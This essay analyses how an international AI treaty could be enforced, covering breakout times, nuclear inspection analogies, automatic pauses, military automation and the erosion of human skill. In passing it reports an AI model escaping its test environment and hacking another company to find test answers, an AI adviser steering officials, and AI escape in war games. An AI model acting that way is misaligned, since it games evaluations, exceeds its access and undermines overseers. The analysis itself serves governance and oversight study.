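Detecting cheating depends largely on how often someone checks. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo contrasts monthly government audits with the live public logs that Plan A would require. A company that wanted to cheat could start just after an audit and have a month before the next one. If rival companies and foreign governments could read its research logs as they appeared, they might object the same day.

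Somebody still has to understand the logs. Kokotajlo's example is work that looks like harmless alignment research but is really training an AI to be superintelligent. A few government auditors might approve it, because only an expert could tell the difference. Verification therefore tends to take longest when people dispute what an experiment was for. Experts could argue about that for weeks, whereas inspectors can count chips in an afternoon.

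A violator could also tamper with the monitoring equipment, perhaps after using millions of expert-level AI systems to search it for weaknesses. Forethought proposes that AI systems worldwide have guardrails against such searches, but concedes that this is tricky because people strengthening the equipment have to look for the same weaknesses.

Decisions take longer when more people have to agree and when they have more to lose by acting. How long the action itself takes depends on the tool. A coded signal could stop chips within seconds, and a strike might take hours if forces are in range, but sanctions can take years to change a government's behaviour.

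Shortening a step usually has a drawback. In the example, the council could act five days sooner by not waiting for the owner's explanation, but an innocent owner would then lose their best chance of avoiding a seizure.

### The deadlines of nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has used deadlines of this kind for decades. Its inspectors try to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, which could be enough for a bomb. In its 2001 glossary, the agency listed target detection times for countries where it had not ruled out hidden nuclear activities. It also estimated how long a well-prepared state would need to turn each material into bomb components.

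| Material | Time to make bomb components | Target for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| Unirradiated compounds of these | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, and thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

Each target is at least as long as the longest estimate beside it. Inspectors could therefore detect a diversion right at the target time and leave no time for anyone to verify it, decide what to do and act.

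Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, found the one-month target for metal puzzling. The estimate of 7 to 10 days seemed realistic to Cochran, who reckoned that Los Alamos had made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. A month was too long to catch a state working at that speed, but too short for diplomatic pressure to work, or even for the agency's staff to report to its board and the board to the United Nations Security Council. Cochran added that the agency inspected less often than its targets implied, because it lacked resources and member states resisted.

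Faster inspections would solve only part of this problem. When a state already holds bomb-grade metal, diplomats have about a week to act even if inspectors notice the diversion at once. Keeping states from holding such material is more reliable because it lengthens the breakout time.

In its 2022 glossary, the IAEA kept its estimates of how long a state would need to make a bomb, but it defined detection time more flexibly, as the estimated time available to detect a step toward one. It now plans inspections country by country. An AI treaty would need similar flexibility because the time available would depend on a country's chips, researchers and existing models.

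### A year of warning in Iran

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran tried to gain time by limiting Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and its stock of enriched uranium. Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) explains that under these limits Iran's declared plants would have needed at least a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Jon Wolfsthal, a former official on President Obama's National Security Council, wrote that the year was supposed to give other countries enough time to respond.

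The United States left the deal in 2018, and from 2019 Iran exceeded its limits. By March 2022, American officials thought Iran could produce the uranium in as little as a week. In May 2025 they estimated the time at "probably less than one week".

A return to the deal would not have restored the full year, because Iran had learned to run more advanced centrifuges in the meantime and would have kept that knowledge even if inspectors removed the machines. Research on AI algorithms creates the same problem, and probably a worse one, because a single published paper can spread a good training method to other countries.

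The one-year figure covered only uranium production at declared sites. According to the Congressional Research Service, American officials long thought Iran was more likely to use secret sites. They also estimated in 2015 that Iran would need about a year for the other steps in building a bomb, although it could do those while producing the uranium. A government training a forbidden AI model might have no comparable work left, because it could use the finished model the same day.

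Frequent inspection can partly make up for a short breakout time. The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes* notes that Iran's breakout time was close to zero before the strikes of June 2025, but IAEA inspectors still had regular access. The agency withdrew its inspectors that month, and by April 2026 they had still not been able to examine the bombed sites. The strikes may therefore have set Iran back while making its next move harder to detect.

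The setback may also have been short. JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* (2026) relays a Reuters report that before the strikes, American intelligence estimated Iran would need three to six months to build a bomb, and after them about nine to twelve months. On those figures, the strikes delayed Iran by roughly six months.

### Petrov's few minutes

Missile warnings leave much less time. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, and one fired from a submarine near the coast can arrive much sooner. Once officers have detected and assessed a launch, a leader may have only a few minutes to decide whether to retaliate.

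On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when the Soviet satellite warning system reported an American missile launch, followed by four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also doubted the satellite system, which was new, and ground radar had not picked up any missiles. He was not certain, but he was right. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

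Petrov's case shows that a person can overrule a machine within minutes, but he had grounds for doubt that did not come from the machine. A duty officer who receives an AI alarm about a data centre would need similar grounds, such as a separate power reading from the electricity company or a good idea of how a real violator would behave. Without them, the officer could only guess. Petrov's task was also easier than a council's in one respect, because he had to decide what to report, not whether to launch.

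### A project on hidden chips

The slowest AI violation would be a covert project using the 1.5 percent of chips that Plan A's census would miss. *Introducing Plan A* says such a project would need more than a decade, so even a council that took two years to respond would have time to spare.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that his team had worked through a case in which the Chinese government hides smuggled chips beneath a hydroelectric power station. They calculated how much electricity the project would need, how it would get the chips and how fast its research would go. Under Plan A, governments could also reduce the danger of such a project without finding it, by letting the monitored projects advance quickly enough to stay ahead. But the monitored projects couldn't advance too quickly, because the covert project would probably be copying their research. Under a complete halt, like the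 one in the draft treaty, a covert project would be trying to catch up with projects that weren't advancing.

Kokotajlo also argues that anyone who expects a hidden cluster to reach superintelligence in just two years should expect today's largest companies, which have far more chips, to do it in a few months. Covert projects would then be harder to police, but the world would also be in much more danger without a deal.

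These estimates depend on knowing roughly how many chips are missing. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The high figure is more than five times the low one. Smuggling also makes verification slower. Kokotajlo worries that the Chinese government itself might not know where all of these chips are. If it doesn't, it could be honest and still look much like a government that was hiding chips.

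### Seizing the declared data centres

A government could instead break the agreement openly by expelling the inspectors and using its declared data centres to race for superintelligence. The other parties would detect and verify the violation within hours. But the violator would have far more chips than any covert project.

If the time a project needs were inversely proportional to its computing power, a project that would take ten years with 1.5 percent of the world's chips would take less than four months with half of them (10 × 1.5/50 = 0.3 years). This crude calculation probably overstates how much chips matter. According to Forethought, the AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the computing power would make an intelligence explosion only about five times faster. The table applies both assumptions to the same ten-year project.

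| Share of the world's chips | Time if proportional | Time if ten times the chips gives five times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 10 years | 10 years |
| 15% | 1 year | 2 years |
| 35% | 5 months | 13 months |
| 50% | 3.6 months | 10 months |

The 35 percent row is roughly the United States' share in Plan A's 2040, so one country acting alone might need about a year on the less alarming assumption. Both columns are too simple. A ten-year project would benefit from a decade of new algorithms that a shorter one would not have. On the other hand, the table assumes that the total number of chips stays the same, but under Plan A it would grow enormously.

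Kokotajlo's own example allows for that growth. A country that was one year from superintelligence in 2029 might be only one month away if the deal collapsed in 2033, because of the extra chips. In Forethought's more alarming calculation, based on the Project's estimate, an intelligence explosion would go 25 times faster if the deal collapsed in 2033 and about 600 times faster if it collapsed in 2040. A year-long explosion would then take about two weeks in 2033, or less than a day in 2040.

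A well-prepared council could perhaps meet the two-week deadline, but it could not meet the one-day deadline by holding meetings. Even at 100 times human speed, the speed Kokotajlo imagines for expert-level AI, a system would do more than four days' worth of thinking during a one-hour meeting. It would do more than sixteen months' worth during the five days that the draft treaty gives an accused state to explain itself.

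### Stolen models and AI cyberattacks

Enforcers usually can't undo the theft of a model, because the thief can keep copies in many places. The breakout time is therefore the time it takes to copy the model out. A two-terabyte model would take less than five hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the data centre limited all outgoing traffic to ten kilobits per second, the same theft would take about 50 years. Plan A uses slow connections like this, which protect the model even if everyone is asleep when the theft begins.

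After a theft, enforcers can still limit what the thief does with the model. Running it on a large scale or training a successor takes many chips, so a thief with a small hidden cluster would start well ahead of an ordinary covert project but remain short of computing power. A government with its own data centres wouldn't face that shortage, and Forethought warns that it could copy its newest models elsewhere before anyone destroyed the data centres.

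An AI-run cyberattack could be over even faster. Kokotajlo described an incident in which an OpenAI model used previously unknown software flaws to break out of its test environment and hack another company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers to its test. A more ambitious attacker might copy data, plant hidden access and erase its tracks before any official had read the first alert. People could investigate afterwards, restore systems from backups and punish whoever was responsible, but only software already running could block the attack as it happened.

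### How fast AI could improve AI

The shortest breakout times assume that AI can do AI research by itself. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that once it could, a feedback loop might produce substantially superhuman AI in "months or a few years". *AI 2027*, published earlier that year, describes a scenario in which superintelligence arrives about nine months after superhuman programmers. By July 2026, Kokotajlo thought there was about an even chance that AI would be doing all AI research by the end of 2028.

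Sceptics doubt that automated researchers would speed up research so much, because researchers also need chips to run experiments. Suppose AI made all the thinking a hundred times faster, but experiments took as long as before. Research would go only about twice as fast if experiments had taken up half of the original time, and about nine times as fast if they had taken up a tenth. The dispute is largely about how much of the time experiments take up, and whether clever AI could learn the same things from fewer or smaller experiments.

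If the sceptics are right, human enforcers have more time, and a covert project with few chips is less dangerous. But Forethought points out that Plan A could weaken this protection by adding so many chips. A chip shortage that would have prevented an intelligence explosion in 2030 might not exist in 2040.

Better algorithms shorten breakout times even if nobody adds chips. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability kept falling threefold each year. A training run that would take a hidden cluster two years with today's methods would take eight months with next year's, and less than four weeks with methods developed three years from now. A violator could therefore hide chips early, wait for other people's discoveries and begin training late, leaving enforcers only a few weeks to notice the run itself.

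Plan A adds a risk because companies would publish new algorithms before governments decided which were too dangerous to use. Forethought warns that a violator could adopt all the banned methods almost at once. The draft treaty's limits on algorithmic research could slow this, but they would have to work in every country with good researchers.

### Lengthening breakout and shortening the response

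Plan A's rival-held codes and foreign data centres mainly shorten the action step. Kokotajlo would use both because they have different weaknesses. A code could stop chips without hurting anyone, but an owner might find a way around it. Foreign troops arriving at the building would be much harder to fool. Kokotajlo expects the staff would destroy their own chips before letting the troops have them, which would work equally well.

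Forethought is less confident about the speed of this step. A violator might secretly disable the codes, disrupt its rival's forces and fly in soldiers to defend the buildings, so Forethought suggests banning each country's military from the region around its own data centres. A third power would make enforcement harder. If Europe caught up and placed some of its data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, the United States would have to rely on China to destroy the ones it couldn't reach. The United States and China could also agree to race together.

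Limits on computing power lengthen the time a violator needs, because a violator who lacks chips must first make or steal them. Forethought tentatively prefers to freeze the number of chips and let algorithms improve slowly, so that less computing power would be available if the deal collapsed. Kokotajlo called this reasonable but gave two arguments for Plan A's approach. The first is that governments can destroy chips but nobody can uninvent an algorithm. The second is that developers with plenty of chips could use a safer kind of AI that needed ten times as much computing power. The first argument depends on leaders being willing to destroy the chips, which is what Forethought doubts most.

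Agreeing on penalties in advance can shorten the decision. The 2015 Iran deal included one, known as snapback. If a participant complained of a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not stop their return. Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later without the other governments having to agree. Russia and China refused to recognise the sanctions, and snapback provided no way to make other governments enforce them.

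### Pausing first and deciding later

An automatic pause could give people time even when the breakout time is very short. American stock exchanges automatically stop trading for 15 minutes if the main share index falls by 7 percent, so nobody has to decide during the panic whether the fall is justified. A data centre could likewise stop a training run if its monitoring equipment failed or its power use left an agreed range.

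With a reliable pause, only detection and the pause have to happen within the breakout time. In the 20-day training run example, an alarm on day two could stop the run that day. Because the run would not be advancing, inspectors could then visit, the owner could have five days to explain and the council could argue for ten. An alarm on day 20 would still come too late, so automatic pauses make fast detection more important.

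Pauses also make false alarms less harmful. If a monitor raised about a hundred false alarms, and each one stopped an innocent data centre for three days, the owners would lose about 300 days of use in total. The council could compensate them for that far more easily than for a hundred air strikes. But a pause does harm if hospitals or power grids depend on the data centre, as a great many would in Plan A's economy. A hostile government might also fake the warning signs to shut down a rival's industry. It would therefore be safer to pause only research and training and keep customer services running, provided the equipment could distinguish between them.

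### When a switch becomes an enforcer

An automatic pause does not have to put AI in charge. People could set a simple rule, such as having a chip stop working if it goes seven days without a new code signed by two officials. A device that follows this rule does not judge whether anyone is guilty, and anyone can predict what it will do. The officials do the enforcing when they withhold the code.

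If the chip instead stops whenever an AI system judges a training run suspicious, the AI is an enforcer. Calling the pause "technical" would hide this transfer of power. An AI that could stop any company's research for three days, any number of times, could ruin the company without ordering a seizure.

The treaty could limit that power by having each AI-ordered pause expire after three days unless officials renewed it, capping how many pauses the AI could order against one owner, and requiring the evidence for each to be published. It could also send the alarm to a human duty officer with authority to order the pause, which would take minutes. An officer who approved every alarm within 20 seconds would add little more than a delay, so human enforcement would be meaningful only if the officer had some independent way to judge whether the alarm was real, as Petrov did.

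Some violations may happen too fast even for the officer. For those, letting AI impose only reversible pauses seems much safer than Forethought's suggestion of letting it bomb data centres without human approval, because the owner could restart a run that was paused by mistake. But the pause would fail if the violator had already disabled the equipment, and people would then have to choose between a slow human strike and a fast automated one.

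### Leaders who explain the evidence away

Faster equipment would not help much if leaders refused to believe its readings. The IAEA confirmed in July 2019 that Iran had exceeded some of the nuclear deal's limits. The United States and Israel bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025, almost six years later. The gap was partly because the United States had itself left the deal and many governments preferred to negotiate, but it also shows how long a verified breach can last while officials disagree about what it means.

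Sharing intelligence did not settle the matter either. According to *Disruption or Dismantlement*, a paper from the American foreign policy think tank CSIS, the United States and Israel agreed that Iran could enrich uranium for a bomb very quickly but disagreed about how it would build the weapon. In early 2025, their joint intelligence apparently showed Iranian scientists exploring a faster and cruder design, but American agencies reportedly still judged that Iran was not actively building a bomb.

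Evidence about AI would leave even more room for disagreement. Kokotajlo imagines a new American president who favours AI and allows companies to start an intelligence explosion because they say they have found a safe method. Other governments see the violation and have doubts, but the safety argument seems plausible and destroying the data centres would wreck their own economies too. They hope for the best and do not act. Kokotajlo calls poor decisions by regulators the team's "number one concern", although he thinks even this outcome would be better than the present race.

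The AI Futures Project has run about 100 war games on the arrival of advanced AI, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. Kokotajlo says the players who lead countries quite often agree to shut everything down, but usually after a superintelligent AI has already escaped. War games are weak evidence about real leaders, especially since the Project designed these. Still, the players knew they were in an exercise about dangerous AI, and real leaders would have more reasons to put off an expensive decision.

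Kokotajlo hopes that transparency will help, because rival companies would have an incentive to expose one another's dangerous work, like lawyers on opposite sides of a case. This would probably improve decisions, but it could also slow them, since an accused company could hire experts too. A violator that needed ten more days to finish a training run could do so by prolonging the dispute for eleven, even if it eventually lost.

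A treaty could take away that advantage by keeping the suspect run paused until the council voted to restart it. The accused would then want a quick answer and have a reason to let inspectors in. An innocent company could still suffer if a rival kept raising new doubts. A country could suffer too if the doubts came from an AI adviser that was inclined to keep the run paused and could predict which uncertainties would most worry the council.

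## Whether the division of labour would last under competition

A treaty council that meets every deadline in its first year could still lose control of enforcement over the next twenty years. It has no army, so its strikes and seizures depend on national forces, which governments build mainly to deter and fight one another. If the American and Chinese militaries hand more decisions to machines to compete with each other, automated forces will end up carrying out the council's orders, even if nobody breaks the treaty.

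### Why rivals might automate

An operator usually steers a drone by radio, and an enemy can jam the signal. A drone that can pick out its own target can continue its attack without the signal, so an army that faces heavy jamming has good reason to buy drones that need no operator for the final approach. Headquarters face similar pressure, because a staff that waits for a person to approve each target will strike later than one that doesn't.

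Suppose two rival states each choose whether a person must approve every use of force. The first number in each cell is the outcome's yearly value to State A, and the second is its yearly value to State B. The numbers are invented.

| | B keeps human approval | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps human approval** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A automates** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the states choose only once, each does better by automating, no matter what the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival automates. So both automate and get 1 each, though each would have got 3 if both had held back.

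Restraint has a better chance if the states expect to face each other for years, and each will automate for good once it finds that the other has. A cheat then gets 5 a year until the rival finds out and 1 a year afterwards. Restraint is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by abandoning it first, if

δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

Here T is what a state gets each year if it alone automates, R is what each state gets if both hold back, and P is what each gets if both automate. Cheating stays hidden for k years, and δ is how much a state values next year compared with this one. With the numbers in the table, the right side is 0.5. If each year counts for 10 percent less than the one before, a state gains from cheating only if it can hide it for at least seven years. If T were 9, hiding it for three years would be enough. A leader with an election coming might value each year 30 percent less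 than the one before, and would cheat even with the table's numbers if nobody would notice for two years.

A state can credibly threaten to automate if it catches its rival automating, because it would gain by doing so. China's threat to destroy data centres under Plan A is harder to believe, since China would lose its own. But carrying out the threat to automate would end human approval on both sides, and the threat would not deter a state that expects to win a war before it is caught.

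The incentives change if automation brings little advantage. If a state that automated alone got only 2.5, perhaps because its weapons sometimes hit its own troops, neither state would want to automate first, and restraint could hold without any threat. Mutual automation would also be stable, because a state that held back alone would still get 0 instead of 1. The result would then depend on what each government expected the other to do, and a government that feared a race could start one by announcing that it was racing.

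Visibility is the hardest of these conditions to meet. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether an officer approved a target, and an army could remove the approval step with a software update. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, says there is no agreed definition of "autonomous weapons". Two governments could therefore disagree about whether the same weapon was a breach.

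### American policy in 2026

The United States government already describes itself as being in a race. In a strategy memo of 9 January, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, adopted the principle that "speed wins". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He didn't say whether he meant the alignment of AI systems or only agreement between offices, but on either reading he was telling commanders to accept imperfect alignment rather than move too slowly.

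The memo makes careful human control harder to maintain, though it doesn't order anyone to remove human approval. Hegseth wants the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release, which gives officers little time to learn where each one goes wrong. One project is to build AI agents for work ranging from planning and decision support to "kill chain execution", which means carrying out the steps from finding a target to striking it. A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. In June, President Trump also ordered the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster, as Weaver (2026) reports in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*.

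Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. He presented it as a response to advances in drone warfare and AI-enabled targeting, and said the war in Ukraine had shown the value of adapting quickly (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A four-star officer will lead the command. Each service will set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon has requested $74 billion for drones and defences against them, as part of an attempt to triple spending on autonomous warfare, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Xinhua (2026, *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"*).

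The Autonomous Warfare Command doesn't exist yet. It needs legislation, and Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that its organisers aim for a first working version by 1 October 2027. If Congress doesn't act, they expect Hegseth to delegate powers he already has. The command's official mission is mostly to build cheap unmanned weapons in large numbers. A person can still control an unmanned weapon, but a force with thousands of drones in the air at once will run short of people to control them.

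Congress may set some limits. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that would require autonomous weapons to allow human supervision, intervention and manual control, and to keep records of how they selected targets. The bill would also create a database of failures and near misses. Pentagon policy already calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", but putting that rule in a statute would prevent the Barrier Removal Board from waiving it.

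The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies and calls for a robotics command much like Hegseth's. The office that would test whether the weapons work as expected faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's version had not moved beyond committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

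Other governments are moving the same way. Ukraine made its unmanned forces a separate branch of the military in 2024, and Russia did the same in 2025. Chinese military planners have written for years about "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI speeds up command as well as individual weapons. None of these governments has said it will stop requiring human approval, but each can cite the others when its own officers ask for faster systems.

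### Restraints that have held

Restraint looks strongest in decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use them. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports that China had resisted nuclear arms talks for months and had previously declined to make a public declaration on the subject. The statement does not provide for inspections or penalties.

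The division of labour could survive competition, because neither side gains much by breaking it. A country whose missile submarines would survive a first strike can give its leader time to think, so a machine that launches sooner adds little except the risk of an accidental war. This reason is weaker when leaders fear a strike that would kill them before they could respond. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in the 1980s to make retaliation possible in that case, although most accounts say officers in a bunker still had to make the final decision.

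The statement has survived a change of American president, at least as a basis for further agreement. Before Trump and Xi met in May 2026, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggested that they reaffirm it and perhaps go further. Trump later said he had raised "denuclearization" and received a very positive response, but Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* notes that he didn't claim to have secured a commitment and that China's foreign minister didn't mention nuclear arms control in his press statement. The Senate draft would turn the American half of the 2024 promise into law by barring AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It wouldn't bar AI from nuclear targeting, but a separate bill would.

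In November 2026 the two presidents apparently went further. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after their meeting in Shenzhen that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This covers conventional weapons too, where speed matters more and the temptation to cheat is greater. But Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Being "involved" is also a low standard, since people were involved in the strike on the school in Minab.

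Older restraints fit the same pattern. Governments banned lasers designed to blind soldiers in 1995, before any army relied on them, and the ban has largely held, partly because such weapons offered little that a rifle didn't. The 1972 convention against biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme in breach of it for nearly two decades. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Using one would be impossible to hide and would probably bring terrible retaliation. A rule requiring human approval of ordinary military strikes has neither protection. A breach would be easy to hide and could bring a large advantage.

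*Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's research centre Perry World House, suggests that cooperation on AI may have better prospects in the nuclear field than elsewhere. That seems right, but cooperation limited to that field would leave out most of what a treaty council does, because seizing chips and bombing data centres are conventional operations.

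### How long an exit would have to last

Successful arms agreements also end. The treaty limiting American and Soviet missile defences lasted from 1972 to 2002, and the one banning their intermediate-range missiles from 1988 to 2019. New START, which capped American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, took effect in 2011 and expired in February 2026 without a successor. It allowed only one extension, which the two governments had already used. Perry World House blames the failure to extend it again mainly on Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about China's growing arsenal. The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement.

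New START limited only the United States and Russia, and it became less attractive to the United States as China caught up. Any AI treaty between two powers carries the same risk. A deal between Washington and Beijing, for example, could lose support if Europe, India or a group of Gulf states built large AI programmes outside it.

An exit is stable if it lasts as long as the danger does, which depends on what the arrangement is for. If human enforcement only has to hold until researchers can align AI reliably, ten or twenty years might be enough, and several arms treaties have lasted that long. A permanent arrangement needs a much lower risk of failure. Plan A estimates a 48 percent chance that the deal collapses or is seriously impaired within ten years. If that risk stayed constant, the deal would have about a 14 percent chance of lasting thirty years intact. A 90 percent chance of lasting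 fifty years would require an annual risk of failure of about one in 500.

The risk could fall over time as inspectors gain experience and governments get used to the rules, or rise as better algorithms let smaller groups train dangerous models. Elections could also change it. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal under a different president from the one who had agreed to it, and a leader who has never seen an AI disaster may notice the burdens of the rules but not their benefits.

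A lapse does less damage if governments can repair it before anyone exploits it. START I expired in December 2009, and New START didn't take effect until February 2011. The United States and Russia went 14 months between the treaties without disaster, partly because building missiles takes years. In AI, a gap of that length could exceed the breakout time of a country with large data centres. A lasting arrangement would therefore need to keep old rules in force until new ones replace them.

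### Losing the ability to judge

Governments might keep every rule about human approval and still lose the people who can apply those rules well. The best-known measurement of this kind of skill loss comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps. It compared examinations done without the tool in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all very experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after. The fall was 6 percentage points, with a plausible range from 1.6 to 10.5.

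This is suggestive but weaker than many headlines made it sound. The doctors treated different patients in the two periods, and their workload or the mix of cases may have changed. In the later period they found adenomas in about 25 percent of the patients they examined with the AI, also below the earlier figure, so some of the decline may have had causes other than lost skill. If the effect is real, though, it appeared in experienced doctors within three months, which is faster than most plans for human oversight assume.

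AI can also prevent people from acquiring a skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Anthropic, January 2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, against 67 percent for those without one, and were not significantly faster. Those who asked the AI to explain ideas did much better than those who let it write the code. The quiz came right after a short task, so it did not measure the effects of years of reliance.

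A 2014 study by Casner and colleagues suggests that thinking may suffer before routine skills do. Sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation switched off. Most could still handle the aircraft well, even if they rarely practised. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and working out what to do next.

A council official who reviews an AI system's three proposed responses to a suspected violation gets no practice in thinking of a fourth, so she may not notice when a good one is missing. Agencies also tend to automate slow and expensive decisions first, and her predecessors developed their judgement by making those decisions.

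Staff turnover would make the problem worse. With steady recruitment and forty-year careers, within twenty years of the AI's arrival half the staff would have joined after it. They would have no earlier skill to lose or recover. But AI could train them better than any previous generation was trained, by generating thousands of realistic cases and explaining the trainees' mistakes. That would depend on managers paying for training that the day's work didn't require.

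### Keeping people able to take over

The simplest safeguard is the minimum level of human participation that Moon and Boudreaux recommend. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that participation should involve more than a signature or passive monitoring. They warn that an advisory system can shape how officers see a problem before they begin to deliberate, so officers must question the assumptions and logic behind its advice. They also propose compulsory human checkpoints at set levels of escalation and decision logs that others can audit.

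Annett and Giordano would also allow more autonomy in time-sensitive operations, with safeguards. This exception is the weak point of their proposal under competition, because a rival can make nearly any operation time-sensitive by automating its own operations. A treaty could avoid the problem by listing decisions, such as whether to strike another country's territory, that always require human deliberation, however little time there seems to be.

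Exercises without AI would test whether the people who deliberate still know how. Other professions have revived such practice after relying on machines. American aviation regulators urged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly by hand more often, and the United States Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, partly because an enemy could disrupt satellite signals. Practising without AI is in armies' own interest, since an enemy may hack the AI or a supplier may withdraw it. American policy currently discourages such exercises. Under Hegseth's January memo, exercises that don't "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomous systems face a review of their funding.

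Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations to test whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to, which requires keeping the expertise and institutions for it. A council couldn't expect its staff to replace an AI that reads millions of records, but it could ask them to provide a smaller service. Once or twice a year, the staff might receive the raw records for a hundred sites, some with planted violations, and produce their own list of sites to inspect and their own options for responding. Auditors would record how many violations they found, how long they took, and whether the results were getting worse. If skills can fade within three months, an annual test would detect the decline but do little to prevent it, so analysts would need regular practice between tests. If 200 analysts each spent one day in ten working without AI, the council would lose at most the work of 20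 people.

That cost is small for a treaty organisation, but a military that believes speed wins may still cut the exercises first. Requiring them under the treaty would help. It would also let inspectors watch a foreign headquarters try to plan an operation without AI, whereas they can't see whether a person approved a strike. Staff who can't plan without AI are unlikely to be exercising much judgement over the plans it produces. A government might keep a skilled staff just for these visits, so the inspectors should choose which officers take part and bring the planning problems with them.
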